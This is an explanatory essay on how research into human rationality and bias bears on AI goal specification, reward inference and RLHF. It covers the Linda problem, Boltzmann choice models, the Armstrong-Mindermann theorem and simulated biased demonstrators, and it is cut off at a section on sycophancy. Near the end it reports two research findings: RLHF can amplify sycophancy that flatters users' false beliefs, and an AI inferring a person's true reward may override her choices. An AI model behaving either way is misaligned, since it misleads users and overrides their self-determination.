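# Does research on human rationality and bias inform technical questions about AI goals?

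## The question and the research behind it

Research on human rationality examines how people reason and choose, and where they depart from the rules of logic, probability theory and decision theory. Psychologists have named hundreds of these departures. Some researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) draw on this work when they ask technical questions about machines that pursue goals: how to specify a goal, how the machine should decide, what goals a training process will produce, and how fast AI capabilities could grow. Others doubt that undergraduates' answers to a questionnaire can settle these questions.

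People matter to technical questions about AI goals because they choose the goals, write most of the text from which language models learn, grade the models' answers, and remain the best-studied example of a general intelligence. It is still reasonable to doubt that findings about people apply to AI systems. These systems did not evolve, they run on different hardware, and nothing guarantees that they will make the mistakes common among humans.

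The two fields have had little exchange so far. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal for a 2026 workshop whose lead author works at the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write that cognitive science has had only a limited role in how companies develop the most advanced AI systems, although cognitive scientists have studied human values and judgments for decades. They call this a missed opportunity. The proposal is meant to recruit researchers, so it is better evidence of interest than of results.

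### Standards and behavior

A normative standard is a rule for how one ought to reason or choose. Hahn (2026), in *Human Rationality in Research*, notes that these standards differ greatly in age: logic dates from antiquity, probability theory and decision theory from the 17th century, and game theory from the early 20th. A description of behavior is a record, or a theory, of what people actually do. The Linda problem is the best-known example of behavior departing from a normative standard.

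Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, gave students a sketch of a fictitious woman named Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students were asked whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement. Of 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, 85% picked the second.

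That answer breaks the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so if a group of women includes 50 bank tellers, it includes at most 50 feminist bank tellers. The rule holds whatever Linda is like and whether or not the two attributes are related.

Tversky and Kahneman suspected at first that the students had misread the question, perhaps taking "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist". They tried what they called "a series of increasingly desperate manipulations" to get people to obey the rule. When the statement said that Linda is a teller "whether or not" she is active in the movement, 57% still rated the conjunction higher. When people were asked which statement they would bet on for a $10 prize, 56% chose the conjunction. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% made the error. Tversky and Kahneman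 proposed that people had instead answered the easier question of how well each statement fits Linda. When students ranked a longer list of statements, the average rankings by probability and by resemblance to Linda correlated at 0.98.

Later work has questioned the size of the effect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, errors dropped from 77% to 27% when one experimenter asked which alternative is more frequent instead of which is more probable. Many people seem to understand "probable" in a loose, non-mathematical sense. But *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, a preregistered replication with 1,032 participants, found that the frequency wording did not remove the effect for Linda. A second character, James, produced no effect to remove. The percentage therefore depends a good deal on wording, and anyone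 who cites "85% of people get this wrong" in another field should also report how the question was worded.

The students' answers have no bearing on whether the conjunction rule is true, and they would be facts about the students even if nobody had ever written the rule down. A cognitive bias, in the sense that matters here, is a systematic, predictable departure of human judgment or choice from a normative standard, so a claim of bias depends on both the observed behavior and the choice of standard. A critic can dispute either one, and the two objections are largely separate.

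The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds prescriptive theories to normative and descriptive ones, and explains why with an example from arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct addition, but a sensible teacher wouldn't use them to teach a seven-year-old. Good advice on how to add depends on both the axioms and what the learner can do, so children and adults need different lessons. Similarly, AI designers need a procedure that a particular machine can run, and a standard alone will not give them one.

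### Three readings of the same mistakes

Kahneman and Tversky founded the heuristics and biases research program in the 1970s. A heuristic is a simple rule of judgment or choice that ignores part of the available information. They argued that people use heuristics because they are easy, and therefore err in predictable directions. In one of their problems, 85% of a city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was Blue. People typically answer that the probability that the cab was Blue is 80%. Taking into account how few cabs are Blue gives 0.12/(0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%.

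Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, agrees that heuristics are biased but denies that this makes them irrational. He judges a heuristic by how well it fits the environment in which people use it. Someone using his "take-the-best" heuristic to guess which of two cities is larger relies on the most reliable clue that distinguishes them and ignores the rest. On many data sets, this heuristic has predicted new cases better than linear regression, particularly when there was little data to learn from. *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, by Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues, states the general position that heuristics are not rational or irrational in themselves.

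Resource rationality is the view that good reasoning makes the best use of limited time, information and computation. In the 1960s, the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person betting on a remote digit of π could fully comply with the standard theory of rationality only by computing the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. When time and computation are limited, the best policy can be to answer quickly and sometimes be wrong. Karlan's *Reasoning with heuristics* notes that resource rationality and Gigerenzer's school both hold that people look irrational only against an implausibly idealized standard.

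Researchers still dispute whether biases are errors at all, and the dispute is sharpest over decision procedures for agents with limited computation. It already affects what we should expect of machines. If biases are plain defects, a designer should leave them out. If they are adaptations to an environment, a machine in a similar environment might benefit from copying them. If they result from the time and computation that thinking requires, a machine with different limits should make different mistakes, and a list of human biases will be a poor guide to them.

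### Utilities, rewards and noisy choices

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If we treat value as just money for simplicity, a bet with an even chance of losing 10 euros or winning 20 has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the expected utility drops to 0, so someone who maximizes expected utility prefers the original bet.

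Utility need not track money. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 where the numbers can come from. Suppose an agent's preferences over gambles meet three conditions:

- Ordering: the agent can compare any two gambles, and the preferences never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
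- Independence: if P is at least as good as Q, mixing the same third gamble into both, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference.

Then there is a function u over outcomes such that the agent always ranks gambles by V(P) = Σ pᵢ × u(xᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ. The theorem derives u from the agent's preferences, so the agent only needs consistent preferences and does not have to compute anything.

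Machine learning works in the opposite direction, starting with numbers and using them to shape behavior. Engineers use a reward function, a rule that gives each state, action or answer a number, as the stated goal of a learning system. Training then adjusts the system's policy, the rule by which an agent picks actions or a language model picks answers, so that it collects more reward.

For many goals nobody knows what numbers to write. Few people could draw up a formula for a helpful answer, though most can say which of two answers they like better. Engineers therefore try to work back from choices to rewards, and for that they need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Boltzmann choice rule, on which people choose better options more often, with errors that are random and governed by one parameter, beta:

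P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−beta × (r(A) − r(B))))

If option A has a reward of 2 and option B a reward of 1, a person with a beta of 1 picks A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. With a beta of 3, the probability is 95%. At a beta of zero the person chooses at random, and as beta grows the error rate approaches zero. Errors are more common when the rewards are closer together. With a beta of 1 and a reward gap of only 0.1, the person picks the better option 52% of the time.

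With beta fixed at 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Beta and the reward gap enter the formula only as a product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves every probability unchanged. The choice of 1 therefore only sets the unit in which rewards are measured. But using the same beta throughout assumes that everyone is equally reliable about everything.

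The Bradley-Terry model is central to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. The language model writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. After many thousands of comparisons, developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. They choose its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. Then they train the language model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The language model therefore learns to score well against an estimate of human judgment, and that estimate can be no better than the formula's assumptions about human error.

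That account leaves something out. Bias and variance are the two parts of a predictor's avoidable error: consistent error in one direction, and scatter from one sample or attempt to the next. Wheeler (2024), in *Supplement to Bounded Rationality*, pictures them as shots at a target. A tight cluster off to one side has high bias and low variance, while shots scattered all around the center have the reverse. When one measures error by its square, the parts add up: average error equals bias squared, plus variance, plus noise that no predictor can remove. Suppose the true value is 10. A method that always returns 12 has a bias of 2, no variance and an average squared error of 4. A method that returns 5 half the time and 15 the other half has no bias at all and an average squared error of 25. The biased method is the better one, and this is the arithmetic behind Gigerenzer's defense of simple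 rules. (It depends on squaring. If an answer is simply right or wrong, the two parts no longer add.)

"Bias" in this statistical sense differs from cognitive bias and implies no criticism. Both, however, are errors that consistently lean in one direction. The Boltzmann rule cannot represent such errors, because it makes the better option the more likely choice at every positive value of beta.

Tversky and Kahneman told students that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and promised them $25 if the sequence they picked turned up on successive rolls. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green in front. The shorter sequence is the better bet because the longer one cannot appear without it. But the longer one looks more like what the die would produce, because it has a larger share of green, the die's more common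 color. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence.

An observer who trusted the Boltzmann rule and did not know what the students wanted would conclude that they valued the longer sequence more. Data from more students would only reinforce this conclusion, because averaging removes random errors but not a bias the students share.

### How the fields became linked

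Herbert Simon worked on both human rationality and AI. In the 1950s he argued that economists should replace their perfectly rational "economic man" with an agent that has only the information and computing power of real organisms. One of his favorite examples was chess. According to an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, choosing a move by the full game-theoretic method would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe, yet people play chess. Simon suggested that they satisfice, meaning they search until they find an option that is good enough and then stop.

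Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, and proposed using it to help construct theories of human thinking. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023) finds that AI researchers took many of their definitions of a rational agent from economics, philosophy and psychology, but have largely not adopted bounded rationality, Simon's contribution.

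A second link is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who works on the foundations of AI and has written at length about human bias. In *Minds*, his 2015 introduction to one part of Yudkowsky's collected essays, Bensinger quotes him as saying that he gained what understanding of rationality he has by wrestling with the problem of building a general AI. Bensinger gathers that Yudkowsky finds it about as hard to say something interesting about rationality without discussing AI as to say something interesting about AI without discussing rationality.

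Yudkowsky reports that work on AI taught him about human rationality, which is the reverse of the claim at issue, so the quotation is easy to misuse. He thought the AI problem was easier in some respects, because people who want to reason better cannot modify the insides of their own brains. The passage is good evidence of where his ideas came from, but it gives no example of an experiment on people that changed the design of a machine.

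### Four claims that people run together

The claim that research on human rationality informs AI can mean at least four things. Each needs its own evidence, and a good argument for one often doesn't support the others. One way to help keep them apart is to ask whether the conclusion about AI would change if the finding about people had been different.

The most modest claim is that the findings describe the people whom an AI must serve. If a system learns what to do from human choices, its designers need to account for how those choices go wrong, and the die experiment shows why. Hardly anyone would deny this in principle, but it is unclear how much knowing the particular biases helps, since an effect found in the laboratory may not appear in a new task. Voudouris and colleagues list irrelevant alternatives, anchoring on a number and stopping a search too early as sources of distortion in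 human feedback, but they concede that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgments of open-ended text. Two cases test the claim: inferring what a biased person wants, and training on the judgments of biased raters.

A bolder claim is that research on human rationality supplies standards for an artificial agent. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (2018) defends a version of this claim. It argues that AI researchers treat rationality as a target, but that the target is ultimately a description of how humans reason, because AI aims at agents that reason as humans do. This argument suits projects that try to imitate human thought but fits others less well, and the paper acknowledges that important parts of AI, such as statistical machine translation, use no model of human thinking.

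Expected utility is the harder case for the argument. People violate its independence condition often enough that economists have built several rival theories to describe what they do. Most theorists treat these violations as departures from the standard, though they would have refuted it if it were a description of human choice. In such a case, AI research takes only the standard from the human sciences. That standard came from mathematics, and measuring people against it may add nothing. The cases that test the claim are decision procedures for agents with limited computation, where human shortcuts might be worth copying, and Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about which decision theories disagree.

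Another claim is that humans are evidence about minds in general. People are intelligent but choose inconsistently, so perhaps intelligence does not bring consistency with it. Evolution shaped people for reproduction, yet they want many other things, so perhaps training will also leave AI systems with goals that nobody specified. Such arguments generalize from a single species. Hahn's position is a useful check on them. She writes that whether an AI system deserves credit for reasoning is largely a conceptual matter, but whether its behavior obeys logic, probability theory and decision theory is wholly empirical. Where researchers can test the machine directly, they need the human analogy less, so it matters most for systems that do not exist yet. Three cases fall under this claim: whether AI systems will come to maximize utility, what human desires reveal about the goals that training produces,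 and whether human error shows how far and how fast AI could surpass people. The first also bears on the claim about standards, because it concerns whether a capable agent would end up meeting the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions.

Finally, the findings might correct the researchers' own thinking. People who forecast AI progress or judge its dangers may share the biases the research describes. According to Bensinger, Yudkowsky wrote about bias partly to find out which biases keep people from predicting and preparing for large upheavals. Whether the findings help researchers in this way doesn't depend on whether they also apply to AI systems. They could fail to help because knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily improve a person's reasoning. Even among statistically trained graduate students, 36% still got the Linda problem wrong. The test case for this claim is bias in the researchers'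 own judgments about AI, including whether rationality training improves those judgments.

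## Inferring what a biased person wants

Reward inference means working out a person's reward function from their behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning, the main family of methods for doing this, takes a record of what someone did and searches for a reward function that would explain it. It is called inverse because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward function.

Copying a person's actions is simpler than inferring their rewards, but a copy repeats the person's mistakes and offers little guidance when circumstances change. Economists also have difficulty predicting behavior in new circumstances. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has varied little, so past data can't directly show how Danes would respond to a lower one.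 Economists estimated what car owners want and used the estimates to predict their behavior at other tax rates. The largest published machine-learning application of this approach that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers there fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travelers' route preferences to 110 million trips and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality.

Most of these methods assume that people choose well apart from random errors, usually by the Boltzmann choice rule. That assumption may do little harm when the data are drivers' routes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a harder case, in which someone smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. The Boltzmann rule implies that an option a person picks nearly every time has the higher reward. A program built on that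 rule could predict the next cigarette almost perfectly and still be wrong about what the smoker values. Checking its predictions, which is the usual way to test a machine learning model, would not reveal the error.

### Naive and sophisticated planners

To deal with such cases, Evans and colleagues used the finding from psychology that people make plans they later abandon. A standard model of this is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies the value of anything that arrives after a delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets how steeply the person discounts the future.

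With k = 1 and the delay measured in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the $100. If both offers are delayed by 30 days, the $100 is worth 100/31, or 3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. But on day 30, the person takes the $100. Someone who discounted by a fixed percentage per day would never reverse like this, because the extra day would reduce the value by the same percentage whenever it came.

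When a person's preferences reverse over time, their choices depend on whether they foresee the reversal. A naive planner assumes that her future self will weigh things as she does now, while a sophisticated planner predicts her future choices correctly. Evans and colleagues put both on a small map of places to eat, including a vegetarian cafe and a donut store. Alice, who is naive, sets off for the cafe by the shortest route, which passes the donut store, and ends up eating donuts. Beth, who has similar preferences but is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids the store and reaches the cafe.

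To illustrate how much an observer could learn from Alice's walk, suppose that k = 1, the donut store is three steps from her starting point, the cafe is five steps away, and donuts are worth 10 to her. At the start, the donuts count for 10/4 = 2.5 and the cafe for a sixth of its full value, so she heads for the cafe only if it is worth more than 15. At the door of the store, the donuts count for the full 10 and the cafe, now two steps away, for a third of its value, so she gives in only if the cafe is worth less than 30. An observer who already knows that Alice is naive and how steeply she discounts can therefore infer from a walk that looks merely inefficient that she values the cafe between 1.5 and 3 times as much as the donuts.

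Evans and colleagues did not build that knowledge into their program, which instead considers a large set of possible agents. Each agent is a combination of preferences, beliefs about which restaurants are open, a type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), a value of k and an amount of random error. The program calculates how probable the observed walk would have been for each combination, then uses Bayes' rule to convert these figures into probabilities for the combinations, so it estimates preferences, beliefs and biases together.

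This often leaves several possible explanations. If the noodle shop is closed, Beth may have taken her detour to avoid donuts, or she may have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. For Alice, the main explanations are that she is naive or that her choices are very noisy. The program outputs a probability distribution over such explanations.

In one test, the same agent makes three trips. She eats donuts on two of them and takes the long way round to the cafe on the other. A method that counts choices would infer a preference for donuts and have to treat the detour as noise. The program of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the cafe, because a detour around the donut store makes sense for someone who expects to be tempted. That probability is only modestly above even, and it rises if one assumes beforehand that very noisy behavior is unlikely.

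Evans and colleagues then checked whether people draw the same conclusions as the program. In the first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe, followed by either Alice's or Beth's walk, and rated four explanations. Giving in to temptation got the highest ratings for Alice, and avoiding temptation the highest for Beth. In the second experiment, people did not see the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and plain preferences more often than temptation, but the program and the people still agreed on the three leading explanations.

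The third experiment provides weaker evidence. Fifty people saw the three trips, and 54% concluded that the agent prefers the cafe. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points, so even their range includes 50%. The usual 95% margin for 50 people would be about 14 points if each person gave one yes-or-no answer. The people may have been guessing, although the result counts against the idea that everyone simply tallies choices.

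All three experiments compare the program's answers with people's opinions about fictional characters, so there is no true answer about what Alice wants to check against. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard of comparison among their priorities for further work. In an interview, Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Evans explains why this is difficult. Suppose you promised to clean the house, but you go to a party when a friend invites you at the last minute. You might have a bias toward the present, or you might value living for the moment. Evans says that telling these apart is difficult, or even impossible in general. The donut program doesn't have to tell them apart, because it is designed to treat the undiscounted values as what Alice wants and the pull she feels at the door of the store as bias. Someone who thought that people show their true preferences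 when the food is in front of them would write a different program and get a different answer from the same walks.

### Any behavior fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalized this worry as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π and includes any biases in that process. This gives p(R) = π. An observer sees π and has to infer R.

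Armstrong and Mindermann make things as easy as possible for the observer, who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. No further observation could help. Even so, every reward function remains possible, and the proof takes three steps:

1. Pick any reward function R at all.
2. Define a planner that ignores whatever reward function it receives and always produces π.
3. Applied to R, this planner produces π, so the pair fits everything the person does.

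Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof trivial. The observer has one known quantity and two unknowns, like someone who knows that two numbers multiply to 12 and wants to find the first. In the Boltzmann rule, the ambiguity between beta and the size of the rewards is harmless because rescaling all the rewards doesn't change their order. In Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, the observer can't determine even the order.

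Even a cautious AI system cannot count on finding an action that is acceptable whatever the person wants. If it could, the theorem would matter less. Armstrong and Mindermann show this using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the reward an agent loses by not following the best policy. For any policy the system chooses, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

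Economists and computer scientists interpret the same behavior differently. Suppose a commuter takes the fast road on three days out of four and the scenic one on the fourth. Rawat and Rust explain that economists treat her as choosing perfectly every day, for reasons that she knows and they can't observe. Under a standard assumption about how those hidden reasons vary, her choices follow the same formula as the Boltzmann rule, which computer scientists commonly use to describe a person who makes random errors. Both interpretations predict the same trips, but the difference matters when designing a navigation system. The system should steer her back to the fast road if the scenic trip was an error, but not if she had a reason for it.

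### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that the simplest combination of planner and reward is probably not the right one. This means that preferring simplicity may not be enough to rule out strange hypotheses about a person, such as a planner that ignores all rewards. Scientists generally do rule out strange hypotheses this way, for example when they choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through any set of data points.

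They measure an object's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then give three combinations that are about as simple as possible but useless as accounts of what someone wants.

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about a daily smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always produces the observed policy | Zero for everything | She wants nothing, and smokes anyway |
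| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants every cigarette she smokes and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always picks the worst option |

All three combinations in the table are close to the simplest that could fit the person's behavior. Adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, turns any combination that fits into a program for the policy. No such combination can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. Each combination in the table needs only that program plus a line or two, such as "ignore the reward and do this".

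A fourth, more disturbing combination negates both the planner and the reward function. Suppose the sensible account of the smoker is a planner p with a weakness for immediate pleasure and a reward function R that ranks health above cigarettes. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The negated pair therefore fits the behavior exactly as well, and the two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of its description, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who wants to be healthy from one who wants to be ill and is bad at becoming ill.

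The argument also requires the sensible combination to be noticeably more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but do not prove it. They point to an experiment on anchoring in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full account of a shopper's biases would have to include how strong this effect is for that shopper and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also argue that much of this information isn't in the shopper's behavior. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a well-known decision problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If observers can reasonably disagree about what counts as a mistake, choosing one answer adds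 information that isn't in the record of what the person did.

The result also depends on the programming language, because the same program can be short in one language and long in another. Someone could devise a language in which the sensible combination is a single character and everything else is very long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by assuming a "reasonable" one, in which simple operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. Few programmers would object to this assumption, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is, and they call these results semi-formal.

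Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the useless combinations remain even if simplicity is measured by running time as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three combinations in the table, but it would still allow mixtures, such as a combination that uses the first row in half of all situations and the second row in the rest. It also would not solve the problem of the minus signs.

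### Normative assumptions

People nonetheless seem to infer each other's wants and mistakes routinely, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn by observing behavior. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as approximately rational. Armstrong and Mindermann treat their theorem as an instance of David Hume's point that facts about what is the case do not by themselves imply what ought to be.

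Asking the smoker what she wants does not avoid the problem, because the policy in the theorem covers everything a person does, including what she says. If she says that she wants to quit, an observer has to explain that statement as well as her smoking. Trusting the statement over the smoking is a normative assumption, though it is usually a good one and most people would make it without noticing.

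The theorem does not depend on findings from psychology. It would hold even for a species with no biases, as long as the observer could not assume that the species was rational. But research on bias explains why designers can't get around the theorem by assuming that people are rational, or rational with random errors. It also suggests what the missing assumptions might be.

In the die experiment described earlier, Tversky and Kahneman could call the choice of the longer sequence a mistake because they had promised $25 and assumed that the students wanted the money. They took the reward as given and used the students' choices to learn about the planner. A designer who believes that the same planner applies elsewhere can take it as given and use people's choices to learn about the reward. The list of known biases is useful for reward inference because it was made using normative assumptions,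 but for the same reason it can't be used to check them. If some students cared more about picking a sequence that looked right than about $25, both the psychologists and the designer would mistake that preference for a bias.

The process behind a choice can also be evidence of what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice and Bob playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and, judging by the odds, expect to win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and, judging by his confidence, expect to lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it judges Bob's hand by the odds or by his confidence. That works only if the labels in the code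 mean what they appear to mean, and for a human brain, one would first have to find the equivalent of those labels. Cognitive science might help by explaining how people decide, which a catalog of their errors does not do.

An AI system that correctly separates a person's rewards from her biases may still override her choices. If those choices fall short of what she wants, the system can increase her true reward by choosing for her. Armstrong and Mindermann show this in a simple model, which they note has no term for self-determination. Someone who wants to quit smoking may not want a machine to force her to. To make the system respect that preference, a designer would have to add it to the reward function or constrain the system in some other way.

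### The cost of a wrong model and the value of a right one

In practice a designer has to choose some model of human error. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used simulated people to study how much that choice matters. They did not use real people because real people have many biases at once, and because nobody knows their true reward functions, so there would be nothing to check the answers against.

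Their starting point is the Bellman equation, which defines the best that an agent can do from any state s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (r + γ × V(s′))

In words, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the value of wherever that step leads, averaged over the possible results, for the best available action. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Chan and colleagues produce biases by altering one part of the equation at a time:

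- Replacing the maximum with the Boltzmann rule gives random errors.
- Distorting the probabilities P gives optimism, pessimism or the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their power over random events.
- Distorting the reward r gives loss aversion, in which losses count for more than equal gains.
- Replacing the sum of rewards with the largest single reward gives people who care only about the peak of an experience.
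- Changing the discounting gives short-sighted people, including hyperbolic discounters.

Chan and colleagues ran these simulated people through 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. An observer program used up to 30 steps of a simulated person's behavior to calculate a probability for each reward function. The researchers scored the program by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward function, so a confident wrong answer received a heavy penalty.

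When the observer treated every person as a Boltzmann chooser, the results were very poor, sometimes worse than if it had ignored the behavior and kept its initial probabilities. Chan and colleagues also used a grid of icy squares with holes and two rewards, which shows how this happens. A short-sighted person walks to the nearer reward because the other is more steps away than she considers. An observer who assumes she considered both concludes that the nearer reward is worth about as much as the other, or more. This is the same problem as the smoker's, except that here the true reward is known, so the error can be measured.

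A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid most of the damage. In many cases, the observer did much better than with the Boltzmann rule when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength. It also did better when it assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness, such as a steep discount instead of a fixed horizon. This is encouraging for the use of psychology, which is better at establishing that a bias exists than at measuring its strength in a particular person. But each simulated person had exactly one bias, and the observer knew which family it came from, which it wouldn't know about a real person.

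Contrary to their expectation, Chan and colleagues found that an observer can learn more about what a person wants when that person is biased than when they are perfectly rational. Given a correct model of the person and enough data, this was true of every bias they tested except loss aversion, for at least one setting of the bias. The observer learned the most from a person with a particular degree of optimism.

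Rational people with different wants can behave identically. If A is better than B, a rational person picks A every time, whether the difference is large or tiny. A Boltzmann chooser sometimes picks B, and does so more often when the difference is small, so an observer can infer the size of the difference from how often she picks B. Chan and colleagues prove that in some environments an observer can learn nothing about the reward from rational behavior but can determine it completely from full observation of Boltzmann behavior.

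They found the same thing in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. An observer with no information would have a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Watching a driver who planned seven steps ahead lowered this only to 1.383, because she merged into traffic in much the same way whatever she wanted. Watching a driver who planned three steps ahead lowered it to 0.690, about the same as narrowing four possibilities to two, because she went off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed and otherwise merged. Chan and colleagues suggest that people might train themselves to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, though they have not tried this with real people.

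Designers might prefer to learn the biases from data, but the theorem still applies, so they need a normative assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that researchers have tried: that the person is close to noisily rational, and that the learner can first study planning with supervision. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed a method for learning biases. Chan and colleagues report that it had only a very limited advantage over the Boltzmann rule, and that its designers attributed this to their deep learning planning model, which was brittle compared with exact calculation. The simulations of Chan and colleagues use exact calculation and a bias specified in advance, so they show how much a good model of bias could help, but not how to obtain one.

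### People who are still learning

People's choices can be poor evidence of their preferences when they are still finding out what they like, a problem that has little to do with bias. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who tries films of several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers. A recommendation system that treated the early choices as considered ones would draw the wrong conclusions. The researchers ask what an observer can prove about the person's rewards, given some assumption about how the person learns.

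One assumption is that the person is a "no-regret" learner, which means that the average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks toward zero over time. An observer can then easily learn the person's favorite, because always predicting that the person's last choice is the best one does about as well as the person does. But the observer can't learn anything else in general. If someone picks the same film genre every time, she may like it and dislike the others, or she may be indifferent among all of them. Her choices are perfect in either case, so an observer can't tell which is true, however long the record.

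The other assumption is that the person follows the Boltzmann rule, using reward estimates that improve over time. The observer can then recover the whole reward function by counting how often the person picks each option, and the average error shrinks as the observer sees more choices. As in Chan and colleagues' simulations, a person who sometimes picks second-best options reveals how much she likes them.

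These results are mathematical and use no human data. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also acknowledge that the second assumption, the Boltzmann rule, does not describe the limits of human reasoning, because a person would need exact estimates of the rewards to follow it exactly. The more useful of their two results therefore depends on the less realistic kind of error, and they leave more realistic learners to future work.

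### Choosing when several rewards fit

If behavior and reasonable assumptions still leave several reward functions possible, a designer can at least account for the ambiguity. Researchers call this partial identifiability, and they call the set of reward functions that fit the evidence the feasible set. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note that most existing methods pick one member of the set arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. They propose choosing the output with the smallest worst-case error.

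Their example is a simulated person who travels along a three-lane road and values the objects on it differently. The program has to estimate how much she prefers always steering right to always steering left, without knowing that the true answer is 0.39. Its evidence is one demonstration and five comparisons. The reward functions that fit this evidence give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the program outputs the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be off by more than 0.82. A method that picked one of those reward functions arbitrarily could be off by up to 1.64.

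The range includes zero, so the six pieces of evidence don't even settle which way of steering she prefers. An arbitrary pick would have hidden this, but a designer who sees the range can collect more evidence before acting on the estimate.

The guarantee holds only if the true reward function is in the feasible set, which again depends on an assumption about the person. For demonstrations, Lazzati and Metelli require the designer to set a limit on how far the person's behavior can fall short of the best possible. If the limit is too low for a badly biased person, the true reward function may fall outside the set, and the stated error bound is then no longer guaranteed. If the designer sets the limit as high as possible, a demonstration doesn't rule out any reward function.

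## Training on the judgments of biased raters

RLHF is reward inference on a large scale. Like the methods that drew the wrong conclusion about the smoker, it treats every error as random. If raters share a bias, the reward model gives higher scores to whatever that bias favors, and the language model learns to produce more of it.

Sycophancy, in the narrow sense of endorsing a user's false belief, shows how this happens. A user might ask why so-called experts lie about climate change, and the model might accept the premise instead of correcting it. Developers use RLHF to improve a model's behavior, but sycophancy often gets worse during the process. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyze this increase mathematically, tracing how comparisons between responses shape the reward and how the reward shapes the trained model. They exclude mistakes a model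 would make without any hint of what the user believes.

### How training amplifies agreement

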